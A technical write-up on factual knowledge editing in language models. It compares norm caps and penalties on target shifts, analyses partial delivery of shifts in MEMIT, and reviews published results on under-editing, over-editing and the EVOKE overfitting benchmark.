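A cap and a length penalty behave differently when some facts are harder to change than others. In the simplified model, the starting log-odds can represent how hard a fact is to change. The next table compares a penalty of μ = 5 with a cap at t = 0.8, assuming the capped search continues until it reaches the cap.

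| Starting log-odds | With the penalty: distance | With the penalty: probability | With the cap: distance | With the cap: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| −6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| −9 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The penalty lets the vector move further for difficult facts than for easy ones, so the final probabilities are fairly similar across facts. The cap sets the same maximum distance for every fact, so the vector moves further than it needs to for easy facts, and difficult edits fail because it can't move far enough. Stopping the search once the loss is low would reduce the unnecessary movement for easy facts, but it wouldn't help with difficult ones.

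Some relations seem to be harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues compared 27 relations with 300 edits each, and every editing method had trouble changing an athlete's sport. For MEMIT, this relation also showed a trade-off between generalisation and specificity, as did the relation between a product and the company that owns it. A cap that suits most relations could be too tight for these two, though the comparison doesn't show that the cap caused the difficulty.

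A cap has the practical advantage of guaranteeing a maximum shift length, whereas a sufficiently difficult fact can still receive a very long shift under a penalty. But within the limit, a cap adds nothing to the loss, so it does not steer the search towards a shift of length 10 rather than one of length 29.

The KL penalty does not measure the length of the shift. It can rule out a short but harmful shift that the cap permits, but only if the harm shows up on the description prompt.

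Length is also an imperfect measure of a shift's effect. *SUIT* took shifts from the usual search on LLaMA3 and split each into two perpendicular parts. One part lay in a plane that a separate search had found to be important for the edit. This part was roughly half as long as the whole shift (about 24% of the squared length), but adding it alone gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67 over 1,000 CounterFact edits. Adding only the remaining part, which was 87% as long as the whole shift, gave 0.59.

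The SUIT method drops the KL and length penalties and instead confines the shift to two directions. In an ablation, SUIT's target search replaced AlphaEdit's, with the rest of AlphaEdit unchanged. On a strict test that required the model to generate the right answer itself, neighbourhood specificity rose from 31.0% to 44.6% and efficacy from 97.3% to 99.7%, while generalisation to rephrased prompts fell from 88.7% to 83.8%. Restricting the direction protected neighbouring facts better than the standard penalties did, although most of those facts still failed the test.

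### Results at different caps

Published MEMIT results cover three values of the cap, but each was tested on a different model. All three rows show scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The LLaMA-7B results are from *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, and the others are from the MEMIT paper.

| Cap | Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity | Specificity before editing |
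|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | GPT-NeoX | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 81.6 |
| 0.75 | GPT-J | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| 0.90 | LLaMA-7B | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 83.8 |

In these figures, the cap's value alone is a poor predictor of side effects. GPT-NeoX has the tightest cap, which should protect neighbouring facts best if the cap were the main influence, but it loses the most specificity, 10.8 points. LLaMA-7B has the loosest cap and loses 7.5. This doesn't mean that looser caps are safer, because the models, the edited layers and the weight λ that protects old associations also differ. The weight was 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for LLaMA-7B.

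Comparing the same fraction across layers is also misleading. The residual stream tends to have a smaller norm in early layers than in later ones, so a cap of 0.75 allows a larger shift in later layers.

Removing only the cap is a more direct test. Su and colleagues report that this made edits more successful but harmed the model's other behaviour. We would expect this trade-off from the worked example, but they give no figures for its size.

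Meng and colleagues varied a length penalty in their fine-tuning baseline, but it applied to the change in the weights, not to a target vector. They found a clear trade-off between generalisation and specificity. The best setting for 10,000 edits reached 99.4% efficacy and 77.0% generalisation, but only 46.9% specificity. The best penalty strength depended heavily on the number of edits, because more edits need a larger change in the weights. MEMIT's cap applies to each fact separately, so its best value may depend less on the number of edits, but side effects still accumulate.

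*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* tests a range of caps on the shift itself. Its proposed method, JEEP, finds two shifts together. One is at the last subject token in the low layers, as in MEMIT, and the other is at the end of the prompt in the high layers, close to where the model produces its answer. The experiment made 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-7B, holding the low-layer cap at 1 and varying the high-layer cap from 0.05 to 1.

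Efficacy, generalisation and specificity each rose and then fell as the cap grew, and the best caps were well below 1. The paper attributes the poor results at very small caps to repeated clamping, which interferes with the search so much that the edit fails. This matches the weak edit in the worked example. Efficacy also fell at large caps, even though a longer shift should make the new answer more probable. According to the paper, this happens because the high-layer shift makes up most of the edit and leaves too little for the low layers.

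An ablation supports this account. Editing only the high layers gave 89.8% efficacy, 56.6% generalisation and 60.7% specificity, while editing only the low layers gave 98.4%, 80.6% and 76.3%. The sweep is therefore good evidence about how to divide an edit between two places, but weaker evidence about MEMIT, which has only one shift per fact and so can't have this imbalance.

JEEP's final caps also depended on the dataset. The high-layer cap on LLaMA-7B was 0.25 for CounterFact and 0.7 for zsRE, and on GPT-J 0.25 and 0.8. One likely reason is that zsRE's coarse specificity test seldom detects the damage that a long shift does to similar subjects. If so, a cap tuned on zsRE could look safe but be too loose for the facts nearest to the edit.

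## Moving part of the way from the original vector to the target

The search produces a target vector, but the edited model doesn't always reach it. A weight update may deliver only part of the shift, and other prompts usually receive smaller doses of it. What the model answers between the original activation and the target therefore matters for both the success of an edit and its side effects. The points in between lie on the line

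h(α) = h + αδ

where h is the original activation and δ the shift. At α = 0 the model is unedited, and at α = 1 the vector is the target.

Take the Space Needle again, and suppose that only two answers are possible. The worked example for the length penalty used log-odds of −6 + 10t for the new answer. With α in place of the distance t, the log-odds of Paris against Seattle rise from −6 to 4:

| α | Log-odds of Paris | Probability of Paris | Most probable answer |
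|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | Seattle |
| 0.25 | −3.5 | 0.03 | Seattle |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 | Seattle |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Paris |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | Paris |

Half of the shift leaves the answer at Seattle, and three quarters of it is enough for Paris.

### Why the answer changes abruptly

In this example, the vector and the log-odds change at a constant rate as α increases, but the probability p does not. Its slope is 10p(1 − p), which is 0.025 at the start and 2.5 at α = 0.6, about 100 times as steep. The probability rises from 10% to 90% between α = 0.38 and α = 0.82. If the log-odds ran from −12 to 8 instead, the same rise would take half as large a change in α.

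The change is even sharper if the model always outputs its most probable token. Paris has a probability of 47.5% at α = 0.59 and 52.5% at α = 0.61, so the output switches from Seattle to Paris between those two points.

With more than two possible answers, a third can be the most probable at intermediate values of α. Suppose Seattle's score is 6 − 8α and Paris's is 2α, which gives the same log-odds between them as before, while London's score stays at 1.5. London is then the most probable answer from α = 0.56 to α = 0.75. CounterFact's standard scoring compares only Paris with Seattle, so it would count the edit as a success from α = 0.6, when London is still the most probable answer.

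### Whether real networks follow a straight line

Log-odds may not rise evenly in a real network. MEMIT places its target at layer 8 of GPT-J, so the shifted vector then passes through about 20 more layers, each with normalisation, attention and a nonlinear MLP.

With normalisation alone, the vector's change in direction is nearly proportional to the size of the shift. For example, if the full shift is perpendicular to the original activation and three quarters as long, it turns the vector by 36.9°, while half the shift turns it by 20.6°, or 56% as far. Attention could make the response less proportional, because the vector at the subject's position helps to determine how strongly later positions attend to it, and those attention weights come from another softmax.

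No published study appears to have taken a target vector from ROME or MEMIT, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the model's answers. The closest experiment used ordinary activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream at the last position after the first layer for two prompts, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α, and measured how far the model's final vector moved.

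In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the most likely next word was "quiet". The second ended in "was in", and the likely next word was "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, the output barely changed near either end and changed abruptly in between. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where small changes have little effect on the output, separated by sharp boundaries.

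For the dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the difference between the scores of the two likely next words, which is the log-odds of one word against the other. The log-odds followed a similar pattern instead of rising in a straight line, so the softmax was not the only reason for the abrupt change in these cases.

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with model size and with training, and randomly initialised models had nearly straight curves. Google's Gemma models were an exception.

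This is only indirect evidence about edits. Vectors A and B come from real prompts, whereas a target vector comes from a search and might not resemble anything the model normally produces. Janiak et al. also changed the vector at the position that predicts the next word, while an edit changes the vector at the last subject token, which affects the prediction through attention. Most of their results concern the first layer. In Qwen2-1.5B they repeated the test after layer 7, closer to where editing methods work, and found smoother curves that still had a clear jump near the middle.

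If edits do cross such boundaries, a weight update that falls slightly short of the target would usually produce the same answer as one that reaches it, but an update that stops just before the boundary would fail completely.

### Computing the shift from a linear approximation

Some relations do seem close to linear, which makes it possible to compute a shift without searching for it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation from the subject's vector s to the final vector o, from which the model reads its answer:

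o ≈ Ws + b

Here W is the Jacobian, a matrix showing how a small change in each number in s affects each number in o. They averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation.

Suppose the edit should make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The method takes the final vector o′ from a musician who did, Cat Stevens, and solves for the shift that would produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

An exact inverse of W would amplify the directions in which W is weak, so Hernandez and colleagues used a low-rank inverse that keeps only the directions in which W is strongest. They inserted s + Δs at the last subject token and counted the edit as successful if the first token of "guitar" became the top prediction.

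In this experiment, Hernandez et al. did test shifts meant to change a fact, and they report that such shifts can control the model's output. But they applied only the full shift, so the experiment doesn't cover values of α between 0 and 1. They also changed the activation, not the weights. If the approximation were exact, the final vector would move in a straight line from o to o′ as α increased, and the log-odds of guitar against trumpet would change linearly, apart from the effect of the last normalisation.

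For 48% of the relations, the linear approximation gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It did poorly on others, such as the CEO of a company, even though the model itself answered those correctly.

The map also underestimated how far the output moves, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a constant greater than 1 when predicting answers. They link the underestimate to layer normalisation. Stable regions could also contribute, because a Jacobian measures the slope at the starting point, and if the output is flat there, that slope will be smaller than the average slope along the whole path.

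Newer work finds more linear structure, though not everywhere. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on the subject's vector to predict the answer's output embedding, which is the vector the model uses to score the answer token. Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding of these embeddings. On subjects not seen in training, the probes' mean reciprocal rank at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. (This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second.) *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) notes that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

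Probes like these only read information from activations. A linear probe can read an answer from a vector even if the model uses that vector nonlinearly, so a good probe score doesn't show that applying part of a shift would have a proportional effect.

### How much of the shift a MEMIT edit delivers

Ordinary edits can stop part of the way along the line without anyone intending it. The simplest case is a single MEMIT edit at one layer. With one key k and one shift δ, the closed-form update becomes

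Δ = δkᵀ(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹

To see what the edited matrix adds to its output for this key, multiply Δ by k. A standard identity for inverses of this form, the Sherman-Morrison formula, gives

(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹k = C₀⁻¹k / (1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

(This q is the quantity s in the earlier comparison of the two updates.) Multiplying on the left by δkᵀ then gives

Δk = δ · q / (1 + q)

The edited matrix therefore produces the fraction α = q/(1 + q) of the shift. ROME produces the full shift. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) uses a coefficient for the share of the shift that reaches each key, and under ROME this coefficient is exactly 1 for the edited key.

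In the Space Needle example, MEMIT's fraction has these consequences:

| q | Fraction delivered | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A rough calculation suggests that q may not be large in practice. Let M be the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so that C₀ = λM. The average of kᵀM⁻¹k over the same text always equals the number of entries in k, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With MEMIT's setting of λ = 15,000, q ≈ 1.09 for an average key, so the update would deliver only 52% of the shift.

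The keys of real subjects may differ a lot from this average. The key for a rare name could point in directions that are uncommon in ordinary text, which would raise q. Averaging the key over several contexts removes some variation, which could lower q.

Gupta and colleagues found that single-layer MEMIT scored as well as ROME on GPT-J, so the shortfall evidently doesn't ruin most edits. One possible reason is that the usual search continues well past the point where the answer changes. In the example, the full shift gives Paris a probability of 98%, and anything above 60% of that shift is enough to change the answer. If the search had stopped as soon as Paris became the most likely answer, even a small shortfall would have undone the edit.

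For a single edit at one layer, λ works as a dial for α, because

α = m / (λ + m), with m = kᵀM⁻¹k

Raising λ moves the result back towards the original activation. It also reduces the edit's effect on every other prompt in that layer by the same factor, so it doesn't make the edit any more selective there. This fits the trade-off that Meng and colleagues found when they varied λ, with the best overall score at around 10,000. In a batch, λ also affects how the edits interfere with one another, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of α.

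MEMIT's scores at small numbers of edits are consistent with this. ROME generalised better than MEMIT to rephrased prompts but had slightly lower specificity. Meng and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to ROME's exact constraint.

Spreading an edit over several layers makes up some of the shortfall. Suppose that each of MEMIT's six layers in GPT-J delivers half of what it should, and that each change reaches the top layer intact. Because MEMIT recomputes the gap after every layer, the share of it that remains at the end is

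(1 − 0.5/6)(1 − 0.5/5)(1 − 0.5/4)(1 − 0.5/3)(1 − 0.5/2)(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.23

and the edit delivers 77% of the shift instead of 50%. If each layer delivered 80% of its part, the total would be about 95%.

The assumption that every change arrives intact is optimistic, because a lower layer may need a different shift from the top layer to have the same effect. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) found that the difference between the two shifts grows with the distance between the layers, and concluded that the error in the weight update increases with this distance and with the number of edits in the batch. Such errors can move the vector off the line from the original to the target, in which case no single value of α describes the result.

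### Measuring the gap, and editing again

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, measured how far real edits fall short. They call a failed edit an UnderEdit and an edit that changes neighbouring facts an OverEdit. An edit can fail because the search found a poor target or because the weight update didn't reproduce a good one.

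To tell these apart, they measured the new answer's perplexity with the target vector in place and again with the vector that the edited weights actually produce. The gap is the difference between the two measurements. Perplexity here is 1 divided by the probability of the new answer, averaged over all the edits, so a value of 1 would mean complete certainty.

To fix this, they repeat the whole procedure. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, searches for a new target and updates the weights. The rounds stop when the gap is at most 1. If each round delivered half of the remaining shift towards a fixed target, the total shift after successive rounds would be 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 94%, and the probability of Paris in the example would rise from 0.27 to 0.97.

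Baghel et al. tested this on batches of 1,000 CounterFact edits. The next table gives their results for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three batches. The scoring is stricter than usual because the right answer must be the model's top choice.

| Round | Gap | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,359.60 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 77.12 | 98.7 | 33.7 | 70.3 |
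| 3 | 9.11 | 99.3 | 35.3 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 |

The targets were already good in the first round. With them in place, the perplexity was 1.04, which corresponds to an average probability of at least 96% for the new answer, so the failures came from the weight update.

The first gap is less dramatic than it looks, because perplexity averages the inverse of each probability and a few failed edits can dominate it. A single new answer with a probability of one in ten million would add 10,000 to the average over 1,000 edits. Most edits had worked after one round, and the later rounds mainly repaired those that hadn't.

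The repairs reduced neighbourhood specificity by 6.3 points over the four rounds. Most of that loss came in the second round, along with most of the gain in efficacy, as one would expect if a fuller shift also changes neighbouring subjects more. Generalisation improved but stayed low, so getting closer to the target doesn't guarantee that the edit works on rephrased prompts.

On GPT-J, MEMIT's gap was already small after one round, at 1.22, and fell to 0.03 after two. Efficacy barely changed, while generalisation rose from 75.0% to 80.7% and specificity fell from 69.3% to 66.3%.

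PMET, a related method, had a different problem on GPT-2 XL. It searches for an attention output and an MLP output together, but uses only the MLP output to update the weights. In the first round, perplexity was about 12,600 even with the target in place, so the search itself had failed for at least some facts. Ten rounds raised efficacy from 21.7% to 99.3% but lowered specificity from 91.7% to 75.3%.

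Repeating an edit can also destroy the model. When Baghel and colleagues ran MEMIT a second time on Llama-2 7B, efficacy dropped from 91.7% to 14.3%. Perplexity on ordinary text was 31 before any editing, 42 after the first round and about 9,400 after the second. PMET was stable on the same model. Baghel and colleagues suggest that MEMIT's less precise updates and something about Llama-2 itself contributed to the collapse, but they didn't isolate a cause. Whatever the cause, a second round moves the vectors for the edited facts further along the line to their targets, but it also disturbs the weights again.

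ROME collapsed on all three models in this study. It had to make the 1,000 edits one after another, so these results don't contradict the derivation that a single ROME edit moves the vector all the way to the target.

### Asking a neighbour to withstand the full shift

To reduce OverEdit, Baghel and colleagues changed the search objective. In one of their examples, an edit changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda, and the model should still say that Apple makes the iPhone 11. They add the term

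−log P(Apple | "iPhone 11 is produced by", with the shift in place)

to the loss. The search now looks for a shift that gives Honda for the iPad but leaves Apple as the answer for the iPhone, even when the iPhone prompt receives the whole shift.

This condition is usually stricter than an actual edit requires, because a neighbour normally receives only part of the shift. If the log-odds rise steadily with α, a neighbour whose answer stays correct under the full shift will also stay correct under a partial one. If they don't, as in the London example, a partial shift could still produce a wrong answer even when the full shift doesn't.

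With this term, specificity after four rounds of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL rose from 52% to 86%, while generalisation fell slightly, from 38% to 36%. On GPT-J, specificity rose from 63% to 81% and generalisation fell from 79% to 75%. Baghel et al. used one neighbour in the search and tested on others with the same relation and original answer, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of facts. The term also doesn't cover other facts about the iPad. On Llama-2 7B with PMET, adding the term made the model collapse, and specificity fell from 70% to 26%.

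### Learning the size of the shift

REACT controls the size of the shift directly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add a scaled vector to its hidden states while it runs:

h′ = h + α · sign(hᵀr) · r

A separate classifier first tests whether the text is relevant to the edit, and h stays unchanged if it isn't. Training sets the scale α, and the sign reverses the shift when h and r point in broadly opposite directions.

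The direction r comes from pairs of sentences that differ in one name. For an edit that changes the creator of the Apple A5 chip from Apple to Google, one sentence describes the chip as a sign of Apple's dedication to innovation, and the other attributes the same dedication to Google. REACT collects hidden states for 512 such pairs, compresses them with principal component analysis, and uses a learned linear map to turn the result into r. REACT applies the shift at every layer.

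With Llama 3.1 8B, REACT reached 95.6% efficacy and 82.2% generalisation on CounterFact, compared with 99.8% and 52.3% for MEMIT. REACT left all the unrelated test facts intact, while MEMIT preserved 94.7% of them. REACT's classifier could explain much of this difference, since it can switch the edit off entirely.

These are tests of real edits, but Zhong and colleagues report results only for the trained value of α. They don't show how the answer changes as the shift grows, or whether a smaller shift would have done less damage.

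Their tests on other facts about the edited subject suggest that some damage remained. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1, the model gave the new answer to questions about these facts with an average probability of 60%, and REACT reduced this to 0%. But the right answer had an average probability of only 30% with REACT, compared with 56% with GRACE, which also leaves the weights unchanged and rarely changes the output for any prompt except the exact edit prompt. GRACE probably stays close to the unedited model on these questions, so REACT seems to have removed the new answer without fully preserving the old ones.

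## EVOKE: what happens to other questions about the edited subject

The same-subject questions in the REACT experiment come from EVOKE, a benchmark that Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. They started from the observation that edited models sometimes give the edit's new answer to questions it doesn't fit. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On questions like this, GPT-J gave the edit's new answer an average probability of 0.27% before editing and 41.03% after ROME edits.

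The edited model tends to give the new answer whenever a question involves the edited subject or relation, even if that answer makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit.

### Four tests and what they measure

EVOKE contains 1,489 edits, all of which insert false statements. One of them moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. Besides efficacy and generalisation, the benchmark has four tests in which the new answer is always wrong:

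| Test | Example prompt | Right answer | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician | 458 |
| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which food is Spike Hughes's home city famous for? | Cheesesteaks | 822 |
| Prefix distraction | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |

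Subject specificity is what earlier sections called same-subject specificity, and relation specificity is neighbourhood specificity. In the multi-hop test, unlike the others, the right answer depends on the edit, so the model has to use the new fact rather than just repeat it.

The main measures are the average probability of the new answer, the average probability of the right answer, and the share of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the new one. Zhang and colleagues call this share the Editing Overfit Score, although a high score means little overfitting.

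The share compares only two answers, as CounterFact's standard scoring does. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as common practice in tests of neighbouring facts. The average probabilities can show losses that the share does not.

### ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J

The table gives the results on GPT-J in per cent:

| Test | Measure | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
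|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Probability of the new answer | 0.63 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
| Same subject | Probability of the right answer | 6.95 | 1.80 | 2.90 |
| Same subject | Right answer beats new answer | 80.35 | 6.77 | 17.69 |
| Neighbours | Probability of the new answer | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Neighbours | Right answer beats new answer | 84.28 | 79.64 | 82.14 |
| Multi-hop | Probability of the new answer | 0.27 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
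| Multi-hop | Right answer beats new answer | 94.16 | 34.91 | 50.49 |
| Prefix distraction | Probability of the new answer | 4.60 | 26.13 | 18.30 |
| Prefix distraction | Right answer beats new answer | 64.81 | 32.57 | 39.32 |

Before the ROME edits, the right answer to another question about the same subject won in 368 of 458 cases (80.35%). After the edits it won in 31 (6.77%), a loss of 73.6 points. Testing only neighbouring subjects would miss this, because the loss there was 4.6 points.

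Zhang and colleagues built on Meng and colleagues' code and kept its settings for ROME, so the KL penalty on the subject's description was presumably active during these edits. The penalty did little at that weight to protect the subject's other facts.

The two losses come from different edits. Zhong and colleagues describe a dataset with a main part of 1,031 edits and a separate part of 458 edits for the same-subject test. The separate part draws on RippleEdits, an older benchmark for the wider consequences of an edit, while the neighbours come from CounterFact. Some of the difference between the losses could therefore reflect the choice of edits.

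The results for MEND suggest that this isn't the main explanation. MEND lowered the right answer's share of wins from 80.35% to 33.84% on the same subject and from 84.28% to 53.09% on neighbours. Damage evidently does show up on the neighbour questions when an editor causes it, and ROME caused very little there. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) calls the pattern a subject-dominant shortcut.

MEMIT did less damage than ROME on GPT-J, but a wrong answer was still more likely than the right one on more than four fifths of the same-subject questions. MEMIT's generalisation was also lower, at 95.2% compared with 99.3%. Both differences would follow if MEMIT applied only part of its shift, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

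GPT-J is a poor model for judging how much knowledge an edit destroys, because it gave the correct answers an average probability of only 6.95% before editing. In Llama-2 7B, that probability fell from 42.37% to 15.23% after ROME edits and 8.93% after MEMIT edits, so the new answer was displacing correct answers that had been fairly probable.

The multi-hop results are more mixed. On GPT-J, ROME raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, so the model sometimes reasoned from the new fact. One edit changed Bhamdoun's location from Lebanon to Portugal, and the question asked for the capital of the country Bhamdoun is in. The model edited with ROME answered "Portugal", then mentioned later in the same text that Lisbon was the capital.

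### What the standard remedies did

Zhang and colleagues tried four common ways of reducing overfitting. The first was a norm constraint, but it applied to fine-tuning and limited the change in the weights:

|θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ ε for every weight i

No single weight could move by more than ε. This differs from MEMIT's norm cap, which limits the length of the shift. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the constrained version, again in per cent:

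| Model | Editor | Generalisation | Right answer wins, same subject | Right answer wins, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 15.47 | 80.35 | 84.28 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 97.73 | 61.5 | 9.74 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 45.44 | 77.07 | 80.24 |
| Llama-2 7B | None | 15.08 | 97.38 | 82.92 |
| Llama-2 7B | Fine-tuning | 92.48 | 46.07 | 18.83 |
| Llama-2 7B | Constrained fine-tuning | 21.53 | 95.20 | 81.08 |

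The constraint removed most of the overfitting but also much of the edit's effect. On Llama-2, constrained fine-tuning still reached 92.7% efficacy, but on rephrased prompts the new answer was more probable than the original only 6.5 percentage points more often than in the unedited model. The model had little to overfit because it had barely learned the new fact.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit ε. Loosening it made the edits more effective and improved generalisation, but it also increased overfitting, which was already pronounced by the time generalisation became satisfactory. The worked example for the length penalty showed the same trade-off.

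The second remedy was to edit many facts in one batch. With MEMIT, batch size made only a marginal difference, and scores on generalisation and most of the overfitting tests fell slightly as batches grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because each fact still has very few training examples. MEMIT also searches for each target separately, so a larger batch gives each search no new information about what to preserve.

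The third was to spread MEMIT's edit over more layers. This reduced overfitting and slightly lowered generalisation. However, the experiment also changed the norm cap, because Zhang and colleagues kept the product of the cap and the number of layers constant. MEMIT's usual six layers and cap of 0.75 on GPT-J give a product of 4.5, so an edit to three layers had a cap of 1.5. Edits to fewer layers could therefore use much longer shifts, and some or all of the apparent benefit of extra layers may have come from the tighter cap.

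A tight cap can make edits fail. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT failed on many edits at a cap of 0.75, so Zhang and colleagues raised the cap to 1.25 for their main experiments to bring the success rate in line with GPT-J's.

The fourth remedy, data augmentation, gave opposite results depending on the added data. Using five paraphrases of the new fact in the search improved generalisation but made every overfitting score worse, probably because the paraphrases taught the model to give the new answer however the question was phrased.

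In the other version, the search also had to reproduce five unrelated facts about the same subject. For the Microsoft edit, one such fact could be that the company is headquartered in Redmond. Adding these facts improved all four overfitting scores. The method resembles Baghel and colleagues' neighbour term, except that the extra facts concern the edited subject.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that common remedies are ineffective, which seems too harsh on this last one. But it requires several known facts for every edit. They also built the extra prompts to match the form of the same-subject test, so the gain on that test may overstate how well the method protects other kinds of facts.

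### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), needs no additional facts about the subject. It uses the unedited model as a guide to how an edited model should behave, because a language model can often use a new fact given in its prompt without forgetting everything else about the subject.

For the Microsoft edit, the unedited model reads "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the ordinary prompt "Microsoft is founded by". The software records the model's internal state and prediction, then searches for a shift that makes the model behave similarly on the ordinary prompt alone.

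The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = λ · L_subject + β · L_output + α · L_new

The subject term compares two versions of the vector at the last subject token, in a layer above the edited one. One comes from the ordinary prompt with the shift in place, and the other from the unedited model with the new fact placed before the prompt. In the longer prompt, attention can carry information from the first sentence to the second mention of Microsoft, so the vector there can reflect the new founder. Zhang and colleagues used layer 15 in GPT-J and Llama-2, and layer 30 in GPT-2 XL, because earlier research suggested that attention carries the subject's information to later positions from around those layers.

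This comparison uses KL divergence, which applies to probability distributions. An internal vector isn't one, so the software has to convert it first, and the paper doesn't explain how. A softmax would be the usual choice, but it would give most of the weight to the largest numbers in the vector and could leave the rest poorly constrained.

The output term compares the predicted next-word probabilities at the end of the prompt:

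L_output = KL( P_shifted(· | prompt) ‖ P_unedited(· | new fact + prompt) )

The new-answer term is the usual average of −log P(o*) over random prefixes. LTI with ROME uses the weights λ = 0.0625, β = 0.0325 and α = 0.0625 on GPT-J.

The output term penalises making the new answer almost certain. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the unedited model gives the new one a probability of 60% after reading the new fact. If the output and new-answer terms were the whole objective, the best probability under these weights would be about 92%. ROME's likelihood term alone would keep rewarding increases beyond 99%.

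An ablation supports this reading. Without the output term, LTI did about as well as plain ROME. Without the subject term, it still improved on ROME, but by less than the full method. Moving the subject term to other layers made little difference.

None of the three terms uses another question about the subject, so they can protect Microsoft's founding date only indirectly, by keeping the vector closer to the one the unedited model would use or by making the edit less extreme.

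| Model | Editor | Generalisation | Probability of new answer, same subject | Right answer wins, same subject | Right answer wins, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.27 | 54.15 | 6.77 | 34.91 |
| GPT-J | ROME with LTI | 96.27 | 10.18 | 28.38 | 69.83 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 95.23 | 33.45 | 17.69 | 50.49 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with LTI | 91.03 | 19.96 | 29.91 | 61.44 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.60 | 21.82 | 45.63 | 63.99 |
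| Llama-2 7B | ROME with LTI | 89.42 | 14.30 | 57.42 | 70.32 |
| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT | 96.80 | 39.09 | 23.36 | 48.18 |
| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT with LTI | 91.71 | 9.06 | 47.60 | 67.52 |

LTI helped in every row but lowered generalisation by three to five points. It also beat ROME with data augmentation on all four overfitting tests. For ROME on GPT-J, LTI recovered 59% of what the edit had lost on multi-hop questions but only 29% on same-subject questions, where the new answer still won in more than 70% of cases.

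LTI was better at suppressing the new answer than at restoring the right one. With MEMIT on Llama-2, it cut the new answer's probability on same-subject questions from 39.09% to 9.06%, but raised the right answer's probability only from 8.93% to 10.86%, compared with 42.37% in the unedited model.

LTI also depends on how well the unedited model uses facts in its prompt. If the model still answers from its training despite the instruction to imagine otherwise, it is a poor guide for the edit.

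### Newer models

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the original study, repeated the EVOKE tests on four chat models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They report how often the new answer wins, so the last four rows below show 100 minus their figures to match the earlier rows. All values are the percentage of same-subject questions on which the right answer wins.

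| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.59 | 21.83 | 25.98 |
| GPT-J | 80.35 | 6.77 | 17.69 |
| Llama-2 7B | 97.38 | 45.63 | 23.36 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 87.12 | 3.71 | 10.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.82 | 42.58 | 27.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.60 | 49.13 | 29.69 |
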